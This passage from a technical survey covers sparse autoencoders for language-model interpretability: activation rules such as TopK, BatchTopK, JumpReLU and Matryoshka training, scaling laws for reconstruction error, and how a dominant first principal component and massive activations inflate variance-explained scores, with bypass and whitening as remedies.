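Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption. Absorption can happen when one latent stands for animals in general and another for tigers. A limit on active latents favors representing a tiger with one latent instead of two, so the tiger latent's direction tilts to include the general animal part, and the animal latent stops firing on tigers. Someone who relied on the animal latent to find animals would then miss the tigers. A Matryoshka autoencoder makes several reconstructions of each state and adds up their errors. The first might use only the first 1,000 latents, the second the first 4,000, and so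 on up to the full dictionary. If the animal latent is among the first 1,000 and the tiger latent isn't, the first reconstruction of a tiger loses the general animal part unless the animal latent fires. General latents therefore tend to end up in the early groups and specific ones in the later groups.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, object that an encoder's scores depend on the length of the state. The dot product of a state x with an encoder vector w is ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long state gets high scores even for directions that it barely matches. Most modern transformers remove this length by rescaling the state before each attention or MLP block, so the autoencoder responds to a quantity that has little effect on the model's computation. To check this, they swapped either the directions or the lengths of states between pairs of tokens.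 Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

BatchTopK makes the problem worse, because all the tokens in a batch draw on the same budget. A state of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 scores 2.0 and beats a state of length 2 with a cosine of 0.8, which scores 1.6. Naihin and Stambler's encoder uses the score

‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w)

apart from a bias and an overall scale. Here a is a number that training can adjust. At a = 1 the score is the ordinary dot product with a unit vector, and at a = 0 length has no effect. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents, a settled at about 0.26. With that value, the long state in the example scores 0.36 and the short one 0.96. Fixing a at zero did not work, since the decoder still has to rebuild the state at its full length and needs some information about it.

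The latents that only the standard autoencoder had learned fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of states as on the shortest, which supports the diagnosis. In tests that try to identify a known property from the single best latent, the new score raised average accuracy from 66.7 to 81.3 per cent, although the standard encoder did better on sentiment. A language model judged only about a fifth of the latents interpretable in either version, so the new score seems to produce more latents that match the tested properties without raising the share that are interpretable. The OpenAI recipe had already removed most of the influence of length by scaling every state to length one, so its autoencoders are not given the length and do not have to rebuild it.

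Two further changes put a penalty back into TopK without bringing back the shrinkage. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) point out that the main loss does not constrain activations outside the top k. A latent can be moderately active on many unrelated inputs without affecting the error, as long as it isn't selected. Their first penalty applies L1 only to these unselected activations, so it does not act directly on the ones used in the reconstruction.

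The second penalty is the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal activations give 2 and a single activation gives 1, whatever their size. The penalty therefore favours codes with a few dominant latents, but shrinking all the activations by the same factor does not reduce it. It is meant to make the autoencoder less dependent on the exact k used in training. Both penalties skip latents that were not selected for any input in the batch, because penalising them would make them even less likely to activate.

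Jacquier and colleagues tried this on three vision models. They measured a latent's monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate it most strongly are to one another. On ImageNet photographs, the first penalty raised this score from 0.346 to 0.474 in the best case, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for one of the other models. The second penalty gave smaller gains and tended to leave more dead latents. They did not test language models, so whether either penalty would help with text remains open.

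### TopK inside the language model

All of these methods analyse a model after training. If an autoencoder has no latent for some concept, the model may not represent the concept, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this ambiguity by building the sparsity into the transformer. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state and sets the rest to zero.

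Switching suddenly to such sparse states would make training difficult, so for the first fifth of training the model uses a mixture of the full state and the sparse one. The full state's share falls steadily from one to zero. Makhzani and Frey gradually lowered k for much the same purpose.

Here the coordinates replace an autoencoder's latents. Choosing the largest coordinates gives them a special status that they lack in an ordinary residual stream. The directions are then exactly orthogonal, with no reconstruction error, but there are only as many of them as dimensions. Takahashi and colleagues found, for example, a coordinate that responds to the concept of work and continues to do so through the layers.

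They trained models of up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens and concluded that the sparsity does not materially harm performance, but their results for the 24-layer models are less favourable than this conclusion implies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| | 1,024 dimensions, ordinary | 1,024 dimensions, TopK | 2,048 dimensions, ordinary | 2,048 dimensions, TopK |
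|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.61 | 33.32 | 38.81 | 35.11 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 48.93 | 49.57 | 53.20 | 52.33 |
| HellaSwag (endings of descriptions) | 32.11 | 25.95 | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.27 | 30.51 | 64.06 | 32.62 |

The TopK models are competitive with the ordinary ones on LAMBADA. On Winogrande, all four models score close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so their similar scores mean little. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25 per cent, the TopK models lose most of the ordinary models' improvement over guessing. At this scale, getting orthogonal directions with no reconstruction error considerably reduced the models' ability.

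### What researchers use now

Most work still starts from an ordinary language model and trains the autoencoder afterwards. Naihin and Stambler took their baseline recipe from SAEBench and describe it as the community standard. It uses BatchTopK with an average of 80 active latents and keeps the transposed starting point and auxiliary loss from the OpenAI recipe. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. It added Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models.

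## How few directions rebuild how much of a hidden state?

Recent public autoencoders rebuild each hidden state from 10 to 160 active directions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes autoencoders with 10 to 150 active directions, drawn from dictionaries of about 16 thousand to one million. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses 50 or 100 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets 80 or 160 on Qwen3-1.7B. In the smallest Qwen-Scope dictionaries, each token uses 50 of 32,768 directions, or about one in 650, which is also far fewer than the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions.

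Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, as do He and colleagues. Getting the desired number of active latents with JumpReLU used to require a search for the right penalty weight. McDougall and colleagues avoid most of that search by penalising the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. With a target of 100, a state that activates 90 latents gets the same penalty as one that activates 110.

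### Reported scores

The share of variance these directions recover is harder to find, because most papers plot it without giving the number. Two exceptions are *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rows for 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

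| Source | Model and layer | Dictionary size | Active count | Variance explained | Known treatment of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | ½ to 8 times the dimensions | varied | curve only | – |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | at least 65% | one factor for all states |
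| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | 16 thousand to 1 million | varied | curve only | one factor for all states |
| Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16, 32, 64 | curve only | – |
| Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | curve only | – |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, all layers | 16 thousand to 1 million | 10 to 150 | curve only | one factor for all states |
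| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 16 and 65 thousand | 80, 160 | curve only | – |
| Delisle and Tan, 2026 | GPT-2 | 4 times the dimensions | 64 | 86% of what remained | direction of greatest variance removed |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer chosen per task | 114,688 | 219 to 301 | about 99.6% or more | – |

The 99.6 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary text. The autoencoders behind it were trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of spatial reasoning problems, about three or four tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 for OpenAI's largest autoencoder. Training ended after 300 to 400 steps, before the learning rate had finished its 1,000-step warm-up. The listed settings also include nothing to limit the influence of a few hidden states with very large norms, which can inflate the score.

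Only some ways of scaling the states change the ratio of squared error to variance. Multiplying every state by the same number c multiplies both quantities by c², so the ratio stays the same. McDougall and colleagues use such a factor only so that training settings carry over between layers. Scaling each state to length one, as the OpenAI recipe does, changes the ratio. Qwen-Scope excludes extremely long states from training.

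Reconstruction also depends on text length. In GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI team found that tokens further into a text were harder to rebuild, perhaps because their states hold more features. The team used texts of only 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues used at most 128, whereas the two newer releases used 1,024 in their evaluations. The older scores may be somewhat better than they would be on longer texts. Error also varied by layer in GPT-2 Small. It was lowest in the early layers and rose through most of the network before dropping near the end.

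The activation rule affects reconstruction error even when the states and the number of active latents are the same. BatchTopK had lower error than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at every number of active latents that Bussmann and colleagues tested. In OpenAI's tests with 128 active latents, TopK's advantage over ReLU autoencoders grew with dictionary size.

### A formula for the error

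*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives a formula that allows a cleaner comparison, since it holds the model, layer and training method fixed. The team trained TopK autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling appreciably. They then fitted the error L as a function of the dictionary size n and the active count k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

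L is the fraction of variance unexplained, so 1 − L is the fraction explained. The states are scaled to length one, so these are fractions of the scaled states' variance.

Rewriting the formula with powers makes it easier to read:

L(n, k) ≈ 0.61 · k^0.26 / n^(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 / k^0.085

The left-hand part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active because k appears in the exponent of n. The exponent is about 0.16 for k = 32 and 0.22 for k = 128, so doubling the dictionary reduces this part by 11 per cent for k = 32 and 14 per cent for k = 128.

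The right-hand part, which the team calls the irreducible loss, does not depend on n. They had not expected to need it, because a large enough autoencoder can rebuild any state perfectly, but the formula fitted substantially worse without it. Noise or other structure in the states might explain this loss.

Take n = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, and k = 128. Then ln n is 16.64 and ln k is 4.85, and the two parts are:

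exp(−0.50 + 1.26 − 0.28 − 3.39) = exp(−2.91) ≈ 0.054

exp(−1.32 − 0.41) = exp(−1.73) ≈ 0.177

The total is 0.231, so the formula predicts that 128 active directions explain about 77 per cent of the variance. More than three quarters of the unexplained variance would remain even with a larger dictionary.

With the same dictionary and k = 32, the two parts are 0.100 and 0.199, which add up to 0.299 and give a score of about 70 per cent. Cutting the number of active directions by three quarters therefore lowers the score by only seven points.

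These scores are predicted, not measured. The team trained an autoencoder of this size but lacked the resources to continue until the error levelled off, so it is not among the fully trained autoencoders used to fit the formula. Rounding in the published constants could also shift the 77 per cent by about half a percentage point either way.

The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders may have explained as little as 65 per cent of the variance, even though they could have more than 128 latents active at a time and the largest had twice as many latents in total. Their L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, may explain part of the gap, but the model, layer and treatment of inputs also differed and could have contributed.

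### More active directions or a larger dictionary

The percentage of variance explained rises when each token can use more directions or has more directions to choose from. The table shows the formula's predictions for both changes.

| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 58 | 63 | 66 |
| 1,048,576 | 64 | 69 | 72 |
| 16,777,216 | 70 | 74 | 77 |
| limit of the formula as n grows | 80 | 81 | 82 |

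A dictionary of one million directions with 128 active per token reconstructs the hidden state slightly better than a dictionary of 16.8 million with 32 active. So in this range, using four times as many directions per token helps more than having 16 times as many to choose from.

The larger dictionary also takes far more computation to train. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs about six times as many tokens. The encoder also does 16 times as much computation on each token, which brings the total to roughly a hundred times as much. The OpenAI team noted that this growth rate cannot continue forever, since the number of tokens each latent learns from would eventually approach zero.

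Raising k takes little computation, but it reduces the sparsity that the method is meant to provide, and each doubling adds only a few points. He and colleagues report something similar for Qwen3-1.7B, where going from 80 to 160 active latents had only a limited effect on the average variance explained across layers. The irreducible part falls especially slowly. Halving it would require a k about 3,500 times as large, far outside the range where the formula applies.

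The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, d, since reconstruction is trivial once k reaches d. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, some autoencoders had already started to rely on many dense latents at around k = 256, and the effect was strong at k = 512. Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens, so these autoencoders were increasingly using the same directions for different tokens. At k = 512 the error also depended much less on the dictionary size, presumably because the autoencoder was making less use of its ability to choose different directions for each token.

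The active count k does not measure how often each latent fires, so a code with 100 dense latents and a code with 100 rare ones both have k = 100. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire often. When strong enough, this penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The formula comes from GPT-4, and its constants should not be expected to hold for other models. In a separate test, the OpenAI team kept k at 32 and trained autoencoders on models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the number of latents a large model needs is not a fixed multiple of the number a small one needs.

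One likely reason is that a more capable model represents more things. If a small model has one feature for programming and a large model has separate features for many programming languages, a dictionary that covers the small model's features will miss some of the large model's. The hidden states of larger models also usually have more dimensions, so more of their variance can lie outside the 32 directions. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

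Qwen-Scope follows a simple rule for most of its models, which is to make the dictionary 16 times as large as the hidden state:

| Model | Dimensions | Dictionary size | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32 thousand | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 thousand | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 80 thousand | 50 or 100 |

The number of active directions stays the same as the states get larger, so the dictionary has to compensate. It is unclear whether always making the dictionary 16 times as large as the state is enough to keep the score level. To capture finer distinctions, the team also trained dictionaries 64 times as large as the state for its two mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token.

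### Few directions can hold a lot of information

A code with 128 active directions sounds short, but merely naming them takes a lot of information. One latent out of 2²⁴ takes 24 bits to name, so 128 of them take 3,072 bits if they are listed in order. The order doesn't matter, and 128 items can be arranged in 128! ways, which saves log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits. That leaves

log₂ C(2²⁴, 128) ≈ 3,072 − 716 ≈ 2,360 bits

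where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For comparison, naming one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The code also has to give the strength of each active latent. At 8 bits each, the strengths would add 1,024 bits.

The 2,360 bits are an upper limit, reached only if every combination of 128 latents were equally likely. In practice some latents fire far more often than others, and some tend to fire together, so the real amount must be lower. The figure still shows why the active count is a poor measure of how much information a code contains.

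Identifying which 128 latents are active takes about 1,460 bits when the dictionary has only 131,072 latents. That is seven bits fewer per active latent, because the dictionary is 128 times smaller. A larger dictionary therefore lets more information through at the same k, which should improve the score somewhat even if nothing else changes. For this reason, the OpenAI team considered it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different sizes.

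Using more latents and more bits can still explain less of the variance. According to the formula, 32 latents from a dictionary of 16.8 million explain 70 per cent of the variance, and naming them takes about 650 bits. Using 128 latents from the dictionary of 131,072 takes more than twice as many bits but explains only 66 per cent. The shorter code explains more because whoever decodes it already has the dictionary of 16.8 million directions, which the bit count leaves out.

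### One direction for every state

Taken to the extreme, a larger dictionary can give a perfect score with a single active latent. Suppose the states lie in a plane, and the dictionary has 32 directions spaced evenly around a circle, 11.25 degrees apart. Every state is then within 5.625 degrees of one of them. If the autoencoder picks the nearest direction and gives it the right strength, the squared error is at most

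sin²(5.625°) ≈ 0.0096

of the state's squared length, or just under 1 per cent. This works for any set of states in the plane, whatever they represent. The directions are like the points of a compass, and nobody needed to look at the data to choose them.

Adding directions can make the error as small as anyone likes, but in a space with many dimensions the number required is enormous. Guaranteeing the same 1 per cent error for every possible state in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small would take more than 10⁷⁶⁷ directions. Real states don't fill the space evenly, so a dictionary fitted to them could reach that error with fewer directions, though adding more would still reduce it.

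The OpenAI team describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary, whose directions are packed so densely throughout the space that one active latent can rebuild any state perfectly. The irreducible part of the formula would have to be zero in this limit, so it can only describe the range of dictionary sizes for which the formula holds.

Such a dictionary would score 100 per cent with an active count of 1, but would still reveal nothing about the model. For example, two states that both involve French would generally activate different latents, and nothing in the code would show what the states have in common.

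## What does the share of variance explained leave out?

Variance explained sums squared errors over all directions, so directions along which the states vary more count for more. Suppose a state has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, an imbalance often found in real hidden states. An autoencoder that rebuilds the first coordinate exactly and always gives the mean for the second scores 99 per cent, although it has lost all the information in the second.

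### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, the largest number was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the layer's roughly 40,000 numbers were massive. They were always in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

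The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced the four activations with their averages over many texts, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five standard tests from 69 to 37 per cent. So the model depends on massive activations, but they work like a constant bias. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that hold them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single MLP layer, whose output contains massive activations when one particular coordinate of its input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough).

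A few extreme tokens can account for most of the variance. In a hypothetical model whose states have 1,000 coordinates, 999 of them each have a variance of 1. The last coordinate is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and zero on the others, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 91 per cent of the total.

Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, in ten models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, usually at the middle layer. PC1's share was between 70 and 99.9 per cent. In Pythia-160M, it was 5 per cent before the first layer, 93 per cent at layer 4 and 45 per cent at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed between 4 and 5 per cent throughout, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

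### Splitting the error along PC1

Delisle and Tan trained their TopK autoencoders, all with k = 64, on these states. To see what the score hides, they split the error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Write v for the unit vector along PC1 and e = x − x̂ for the error. By Pythagoras,

‖e‖² = (v·e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

where e⊥ is the part of the error at right angles to v. The deviation from the mean, x − x̄, splits in the same way.

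Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the fraction of variance unexplained. Write U₁ for the same fraction measured along PC1 only, and U₂ for the fraction measured over all the other directions together. If the total variance is V, the error along PC1 is U₁wV and the error elsewhere is U₂(1 − w)V. Adding them and dividing by V gives

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

The autoencoders rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly. Less than 0.3 per cent of their total error lay along it, so the first term nearly vanishes and

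U₂ ≈ U / (1 − w)

The reported score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). The measured factors agreed with this to within 0.2 per cent.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the most extreme case, PC1 holds about 998.88 of every 1,000 units of variance, and all the other directions share the remaining 1.12. The autoencoder's total error is 0.37 units, so it explains 99.96 per cent of the variance. Nearly all of that error falls outside PC1, so the autoencoder misses about 33 per cent of the variance there (0.37/1.12). A reconstruction that kept only the PC1 coefficient, one number per token, would have explained 99.89 per cent of the total variance.

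| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained, total | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 72% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
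| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the best reconstruction of the nine models by total score but the worst outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B, which has the worst total score, ranks in the middle outside PC1.

High scores on unnormalised states are therefore hard to interpret unless PC1's share is known. The spatial reasoning study in the previous section reported about 99.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the first row. If PC1 was as dominant at the layers that study used, a single coefficient could have scored as high. The problem also affects vision models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses variance explained as its main measure of reconstruction and reports 99.78 per cent on states that had been centred but not rescaled. If PC1 held 99 per cent of the variance there, the reconstruction could still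 miss 22 per cent of the remaining variance. In DINOv2-base, another vision model, Delisle and Tan found a total score of 98.7 per cent but only 66 per cent outside PC1.

The autoencoders did learn something beyond PC1. The first section gave the GPT-2 figures from a comparison with PCA in which both methods used all 64 coefficients outside PC1. Across nine models, PCA left 34 to 74 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained when it used the same 64 components for every token, and 21 to 64 per cent when it used the best 64 for each token. The autoencoders left 12 to 32 per cent. (This comparison used different tokens from the table above, so the figures differ slightly.) Still, explaining "most of the variance" is a much weaker claim when the share is 70 or 80 per cent than when it is 99 per cent.

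### How latents tile PC1

A single latent pointing along PC1 could rebuild that component, but most of the autoencoders instead used dozens of latents that each point partly along it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles.

A two-latent example shows how this works. Let u be any direction at right angles to v, and take two latents with directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

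The two latents' directions, cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u, add up to 2 cos θ · v because the parts along u cancel. If both latents have the activation a/(2 cos θ), they rebuild the state a·v exactly. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90 degrees, so infinitely many pairs of directions give a perfect reconstruction. TopK does not favor any of these pairs as long as the number of active latents is within k, so two training runs with different seeds can learn different pairs.

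Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions get worse when they set one latent to zero. This also makes tiles look more important than they are. At θ = 60 degrees, both activations equal a. Removing one latent leaves a·d₂, which is wrong by a/2 along v and by (√3/2)a along u. Three quarters of the squared error therefore lies along u, where the original state had no component. Removing both latents gives the same total squared error, a², but all of it lies along v.

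Real autoencoders seem to behave this way. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its live latents. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if another run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. At most 2.6 per cent of the tiles were shared, while the few latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 picked at random. In four models, removing only the parts of important latents at right angles to PC1 did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latents. That fits the idea that the harm comes from broken cancellation.

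The example also suggests penalising the sum of activations. The two activations add up to a/cos θ, whereas a latent along v needs only a, so the penalty should favour latents that point along PC1. On GPT-2, adding this L1 penalty to TopK raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty reached 95 to 100 per cent in every model tested. Later designs omit the penalty because it shrinks activations.

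The explanation is incomplete, though. With the penalty, the number of GPT-2 latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, but it would have fallen if GPT-2 had behaved like the example. Most of the top 50 were still partly aligned, but they now recurred between runs, so the penalty seems to have made the selection of these latents more consistent without replacing them with a single one.

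### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan propose leaving PC1 out of the autoencoder's job. They call this bypass, and it takes three steps:

1. Find v from a sample of centred states.
2. Subtract (v·x)v from each centred state x and train the autoencoder on what is left.
3. Add the PC1 part and the mean back to the autoencoder's output before using it.

In the affected models, the shared fraction of the top 50 latents rose from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The shared fraction of the whole dictionary changed much less and stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so PC1 isn't the main reason dictionaries differ between seeds.

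Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved, with error falling by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. The difference comes from how many latents the standard autoencoders had been using for PC1. On tokens with very long states, those for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, they used only one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Bypass uses one extra coefficient per token. When k was reduced to 63 to compensate, 99 per cent of the gain remained in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models.

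The bypass also made the top-ranked latents more useful. In one test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 latents to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard autoencoder but worked 37.5 per cent of the time after bypass. In Gemma-2-2B, which didn't have the problem to begin with, the rate was about 64 per cent either way. Results for classifiers that used 20 latents chosen for a particular task differed by less than one percentage point on average. Someone who picks latents for a known property may therefore never notice the tiles that make up most of the top of an importance ranking. For a dictionary that is already trained, leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well as retraining.

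### Whitening

A more general remedy is to rescale every direction. Whitening rotates the states onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so each has a variance of one. It has long been standard in sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, applied it to states from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They computed the reconstruction error after undoing the rescaling, so high-variance directions still counted for more in the error, even though they no longer dominated the encoder's input.

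For TopK autoencoders, average variance explained fell from 84 to 79 per cent, while the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent rose from 75 to 81 per cent. Two tests of whether latents separate different properties showed no significant change. ReLU autoencoders improved on all three tests. The largest reported gain, 372 per cent, is small in absolute terms, from 0.02 to 0.10. Sarawatula and Klindt also note that treating all directions equally has a drawback, because some of them may be noise.

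Delisle and Tan's results from whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B show how misleading the total score can be. Total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but error outside PC1 fell by 39 per cent, slightly more than with bypass at the same number of coefficients. The language model also predicted text better with the whitened autoencoder's reconstructions than with the standard one's. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed the error outside PC1 by less than 2 per cent. Whitening or removing PC1 seems worthwhile mainly when PC1 is as dominant as in Qwen-2.5-7B.

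### How far the problem reaches

These autoencoders were small, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 32,768 latents, and their training reused the same 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, doubling the number of latents reduced the error outside PC1 from 15 to 13 per cent, but the typical number of tiles did not fall. The formula for the split holds for any dictionary size.

Short texts make PC1 look more dominant, because massive activations often occur at the first token, which is a larger share of a short text. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also tested one public Pythia-160M autoencoder on texts of different lengths. Its total score was 97.6 per cent on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1 per cent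 on texts of 2,049. Outside PC1 it scored 81 and 82 per cent respectively, so the drop in the total score had almost nothing to do with reconstruction quality.

Most released dictionaries are much less affected. Delisle and Tan measured 50 of them, and their results include some of the numbers that the original papers only plotted. The table gives one example from each of five releases.

| Release | Model and layer | Dictionary size | Active count | Variance explained, total | Variance explained outside PC1 |
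|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 74 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 89% | 75% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme states | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 72% | 72% |

The OpenAI recipe scales every state to length one, so a massive activation can't dominate. For the GPT-2 dictionary, the share of variance left unexplained outside PC1 is 10.9 times the share left unexplained overall when measured on the original states, but 1.03 times when measured on the scaled ones. The measurements for the Gemma and Llama dictionaries left out the special tokens that open and close a text. These dictionaries are much larger, but they still leave between 15 and 32 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

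The Qwen-Scope autoencoder for layer 18 was trained without extreme hidden states. With 100 active latents, it explains 72 per cent of the variance on ordinary tokens. Including the 0.8 per cent of tokens with extreme states raises the score to 85 per cent, even though the error outside the first principal component (PC1) is then about 16 times the variance there. The score rises because, with these tokens included, 99 per cent of the variance lies along PC1. The autoencoder reconstructs PC1 roughly correctly, which outweighs its very poor reconstruction of the other directions.

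### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Even without PC1, the score measures how much the states vary, which may not match how much of that variation the model uses. The usual measure of use is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. PC1 holds about 97 per cent of the variance in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's coefficient with its overall mean, the loss rose by 0.80 in GPT-2 and by 2.01 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they used the mean for the token's position instead, the loss rose by 0.004 in GPT-2 and by less than 0.001 in Llama-3.1-8B. For predicting text, a short table of the mean coefficient at each position could therefore replace nearly all of the variance in PC1.

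To test a whole reconstruction, researchers substitute it into the running model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes a typical procedure, which runs the model three times on the same texts. The first run is normal. In the second, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the hidden state at one layer, and the later layers continue from there. In the third, a vector of zeros replaces the state. The three losses give

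loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_normal)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an autoencoder scores 0 per cent on this measure if it always outputs zeros and 100 per cent if it reconstructs its input perfectly.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports 98.2 per cent of the loss recovered for the 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4. It also reports that substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction for the original hidden states raised GPT-4's loss to about that of a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

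Both figures describe the same increase in loss, but one compares it with the increase caused by zeros and the other with the improvement gained from more training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18, while zeros raise it by 10, so the reconstruction recovers 98.2 per cent. But language models improve slowly with compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.18, the reconstruction's loss matches that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A much worse reconstruction, with a loss of 3.00, would still recover 90 per cent, but at the same rate of improvement it would match a model trained with a few millionths of the compute.

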